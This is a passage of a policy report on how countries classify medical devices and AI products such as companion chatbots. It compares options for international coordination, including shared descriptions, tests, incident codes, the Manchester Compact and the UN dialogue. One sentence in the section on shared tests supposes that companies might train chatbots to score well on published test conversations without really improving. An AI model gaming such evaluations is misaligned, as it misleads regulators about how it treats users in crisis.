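In another test, a model trained only on American and Chinese records had to classify European devices. It almost never recognised the EU's lowest class, class I, with an F1 score of 0.001, and put 97.9 per cent of those devices in class II. The most likely reason is that the EU's class I contains every device that no stricter rule covers, while the American and Chinese systems assign particular products to their lowest class. The failure persisted when the researchers gave class I the same share of devices in all three places. Without class I, the model's overall score rose from 0.384 to 0.745, so the higher classes had more in common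 across the three systems.

Han and Ceross do not treat a low gain as proof that the systems are incompatible, because their study has several limits. The descriptions in European records average only 36 characters, and human annotators could not determine 51.7 per cent of the factors they looked for in them. The seven factors are one possible way to express EU law, and they overlap with product types such as orthopaedic implants. The records show which class a device received but not the regulator's reasoning.

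The symmetric result is also weak evidence that the factors have no influence outside the EU, because they added only 0.006 even in the EU, where the law expressly uses them. The symmetric method took the factors from text the model already had, so they could add little new information in any jurisdiction.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that regulators who use the same words, such as "Class I", may classify products differently. Han and Ceross also found that implantable and invasive devices were associated with the highest class in all three jurisdictions, so the study does not show that shared vocabulary is useless. It is weak evidence about chatbots, which are neither sterile nor implantable. The different treatment of home triage tools in the EU, the United States and China is more direct evidence on AI, though it comes from a handful of rules rather than thousands of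 records.

### What existing bodies have achieved

The IMDRF has come closest to a shared classification for medical software. Its 2014 framework has four categories, and the EU adapted it for the table in its guidance on Rule 11. But the forum cannot require its members to use the categories. The framework would put a home triage tool for life-threatening conditions in its second-highest category, but the EU, the United States and China, all members of the forum, still treat such a tool differently.

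In 2025 the IMDRF published a more modest document that sets out what makers should describe about their software, including its intended use and the people it is for, and leaves each regulator to choose the class.

Device regulators have gone further with audits. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all rely on one inspection of a manufacturer's quality system, but each still decides whether to allow a product. In February 2026 the FDA also began basing its quality system rules on ISO 13485, an international standard that European manufacturers widely use. A company can now run much the same quality system for the United States and Europe, even if they classify its product differently.

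Technical standards for AI have so far done less for international coordination. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, focuses on how an organisation manages its AI, while the AI Act is more concerned with whether a particular product endangers people's health, safety or rights. The standard therefore did not match the Act's requirements for a quality management system, and European standards bodies began drafting their own.

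IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, has made it easier to investigate conduct that countries classify differently. More than 120 authorities have signed its 2002 information-sharing agreement, which lets one regulator ask another for trading and bank records. The other regulator cannot refuse simply because the conduct would be legal in its own country. India's regulator could therefore seek records about an unregistered "black box" algorithm from a country that does not register algorithms. But the agreement doesn't settle whether an AI developer needs a licence.

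The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention use very similar wording. This unusual agreement makes it less likely that a product will count as AI under one of these texts but not the other. However, nobody seriously disputes that ChatGPT is AI, and it is harder to decide which other legal categories it belongs to.

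The OECD's work on incidents is at an earlier stage. Its AI Incidents Monitor collects cases from news reports, so it misses harms that journalists don't notice. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of them mandatory for anyone using it. A medical regulator and an online safety regulator could both add those items to their existing forms. But no regulator has to adopt the framework, and its value will depend on how many do.

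In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The treaty requires countries to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. But each country can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to companies or address the risks from companies' use of AI another way. A country can therefore join without changing how it classifies a companion chatbot. This flexibility made it easier for the United States, the UK and the EU to sign the same text, but it also means the treaty does little to align their categories.

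### Four ways to coordinate

Governments could pursue a single category, or they could leave categories alone and share something else.

| Approach | What countries must agree on | Existing example | Effect on the emotional support chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared category | Definition, risk classes and duties | Medical devices within the EU | The same classification in every participating country |
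| Mutual recognition | That each other's checks are good enough | EU and Swiss medical devices until 2021 | One certificate for several markets, if the chatbot needs one |
| Shared descriptions | Which facts to record about a product | IMDRF document of 2025 | One file for regulators that apply different laws |
| Shared tests or incident data | How to run a test or record a harm | IMDRF codes for device incidents | Comparable evidence on how it treats users in crisis |

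A single shared category would remove the most confusion, but countries would have to keep interpreting it the same way. The EU has a common legislature, official guidance and a court whose interpretations bind every member state, yet the Court of Justice was still explaining in July 2026 what makes a product a medical device. Countries without a common court could adopt the same definition and gradually interpret it differently.

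Mutual recognition requires less agreement but more trust. It suits products that both sides already review, such as high-risk medical devices. If one side's checks are weaker, companies have a reason to apply there first. One-sided recognition is easier to arrange, as Britain and Switzerland have found with EU certificates, but it doesn't help a country's own manufacturers sell in the other market.

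Under the third approach, regulators would agree on how to describe a product and then classify it under their own laws. A standard file on the support chatbot could record whether it remembers users, analyses symptoms, searches the web or talks to minors, and what it does when someone mentions suicide. A device regulator would look first at whether it analyses symptoms, while New York's attorney general would look first at whether it remembers users. An OECD framework published in 2022 already describes AI systems by features such as their users, data and tasks.

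Prabhakar and colleagues use a related method to compare countries' AI policies. They score what a country's laws and guidance provide, such as whether the people affected by an AI system have any protection. They record separately whether each document is legally binding, because voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a statute and still carry no penalty. This lets them compare countries without treating their legal instruments as equivalent.

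Regulators would depend on the company to describe its product accurately, and a company that wants to avoid device law has a reason to leave out that many users treat its chatbot as a therapist. The description would also go out of date whenever the company added a feature, so regulators would need some power to check it.

Shared tests could supply that check. Several regulators could test a chatbot on the same simulated conversations with suicidal users, in different languages, and publish the results. New York could use them to judge whether a company's crisis protocol works, and the FDA could use them to judge whether a chatbot is safe enough to sell as therapy. Regulators would still disagree on some questions, such as whether the provider should alert a relative without the user's consent. The tests could record what happened, and each regulator could decide whether it was acceptable.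 But companies might train their models to do well on the published conversations without improving much on others.

Incident data would show what happens to real users. The IMDRF has standard codes for what went wrong with a device and how it affected the patient, and both American and European incident reports use them. Companion chatbots would need additional codes, perhaps for emotional dependence or for a missed sign of suicidal intent. It would often be hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the harm, and companies may be reluctant to report cases that lawyers could use against them. Privacy law would also limit how much of a conversation regulators could send abroad.

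Shared descriptions and incident codes are probably the best place to start, because regulators could adopt many of them without asking a legislature to change a legal category. They would also show where a shared category might be worthwhile. If two countries recorded the same harms from the same features for several years, their officials would at least be working from similar facts.

### Is divergence useful?

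Some divergence may be worth keeping. In 1932 US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis said a state could serve as a laboratory, trying new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Companion chatbot laws could work this way. California lets a parent turn on a chatbot's memory for a child, and New York does not. If teenagers do better under one of these rules, other legislatures can copy it.

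A worldwide rule could also spread a mistake. If governments had agreed on a shared law for companion chatbots in 2025, it might have relied mainly on the reminders whose value Fraser and colleagues doubted. New York and California adopted stronger measures the following year, but renegotiating a treaty would have taken far longer.

Other differences reflect values that people hold for good reasons, such as the American protection of speech and the European protection of health data. Most democracies would not accept a shared category for companion chatbots that included China's political and moral rules. People can also reasonably disagree about how far the law should protect lonely adults from chatbots they enjoy.

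But researchers learn little from experiments unless someone measures the results in a comparable way. New York and California do not require companies to report a common measure of teenagers' well-being, so a difference between the two states could easily go unnoticed. A company might also follow the stricter rule in both states, which would leave researchers nothing to compare. And an ethics committee would have to approve the design of a real experiment on children.

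Much of the divergence has little to do with values. Infermedica's two EU classes and Britain's lighter classes for medical software are partly accidents of timing. Nobody would lose an important freedom if governments removed differences like these.

The argument for experimentation is weakest when one country's mistake can hurt people elsewhere. A poor New York rule on chatbot memory would mostly harm New Yorkers, but if a country lets a developer release a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, the victims could be anywhere. Governments therefore have a stronger case for common rules on the most dangerous models than on companion apps.

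### The Manchester Compact and the UN dialogue

Recent diplomacy has focused on advanced AI in general and mostly avoided product categories. Prabhakar and colleagues note that it has not produced a common approach. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 drew attention to the risks of the most advanced systems, and companies made voluntary commitments in Seoul in 2024. The United States and the UK did not sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025.

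On 30 November 2026 the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI among the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
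- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact is still a proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the UK will take over the presidency. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) dates the Manchester leaders' meeting to 27 and 28 November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

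Burnham presented the principles to a parliamentary committee as the start of a conversation. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records him saying that they would help because "then we are all talking the same language". Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, asked whether AI companies would accept the principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

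The compact is aimed mainly at the developers of the most advanced models, so it does not require countries to agree on what counts as a medical device, a search engine or a companion chatbot. But governments would still have to agree on which developers it covers, who counts as independent and what counts as an incident. Two governments could endorse the same principle but report different incidents if one counted only cases in which people lost control of an AI system and the other also counted suicides after long conversations with a chatbot. G20 declarations are also not legally binding, so a common definition would need national laws or company commitments to take effect.

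The United Nations has a much wider membership but an even less specific plan. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries attended, and it was the first forum of its kind mandated by the UN General Assembly. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

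Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as the priorities. Governments did not all share them. A post on EJIL: Talk! found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law, while the statements from Japan, Turkey and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. According to the post, there is more hope of commitments on access to AI technology and on countries' ability to govern it. Those aims do not depend on shared categories, because a country can train its officials or gain access to computing power without deciding whether a companion chatbot is a health device.

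The UN's scientific panel on AI may have more influence on how regulators see particular products. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the panel's 40 experts spent three months on their first report and warned in a preliminary version that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. A respected summary of the evidence on emotional dependence, for example, could help a health regulator in one country and an online safety regulator in another. But to say how common such harm is, the panel would need figures that national regulators do not yet collect in the same way.
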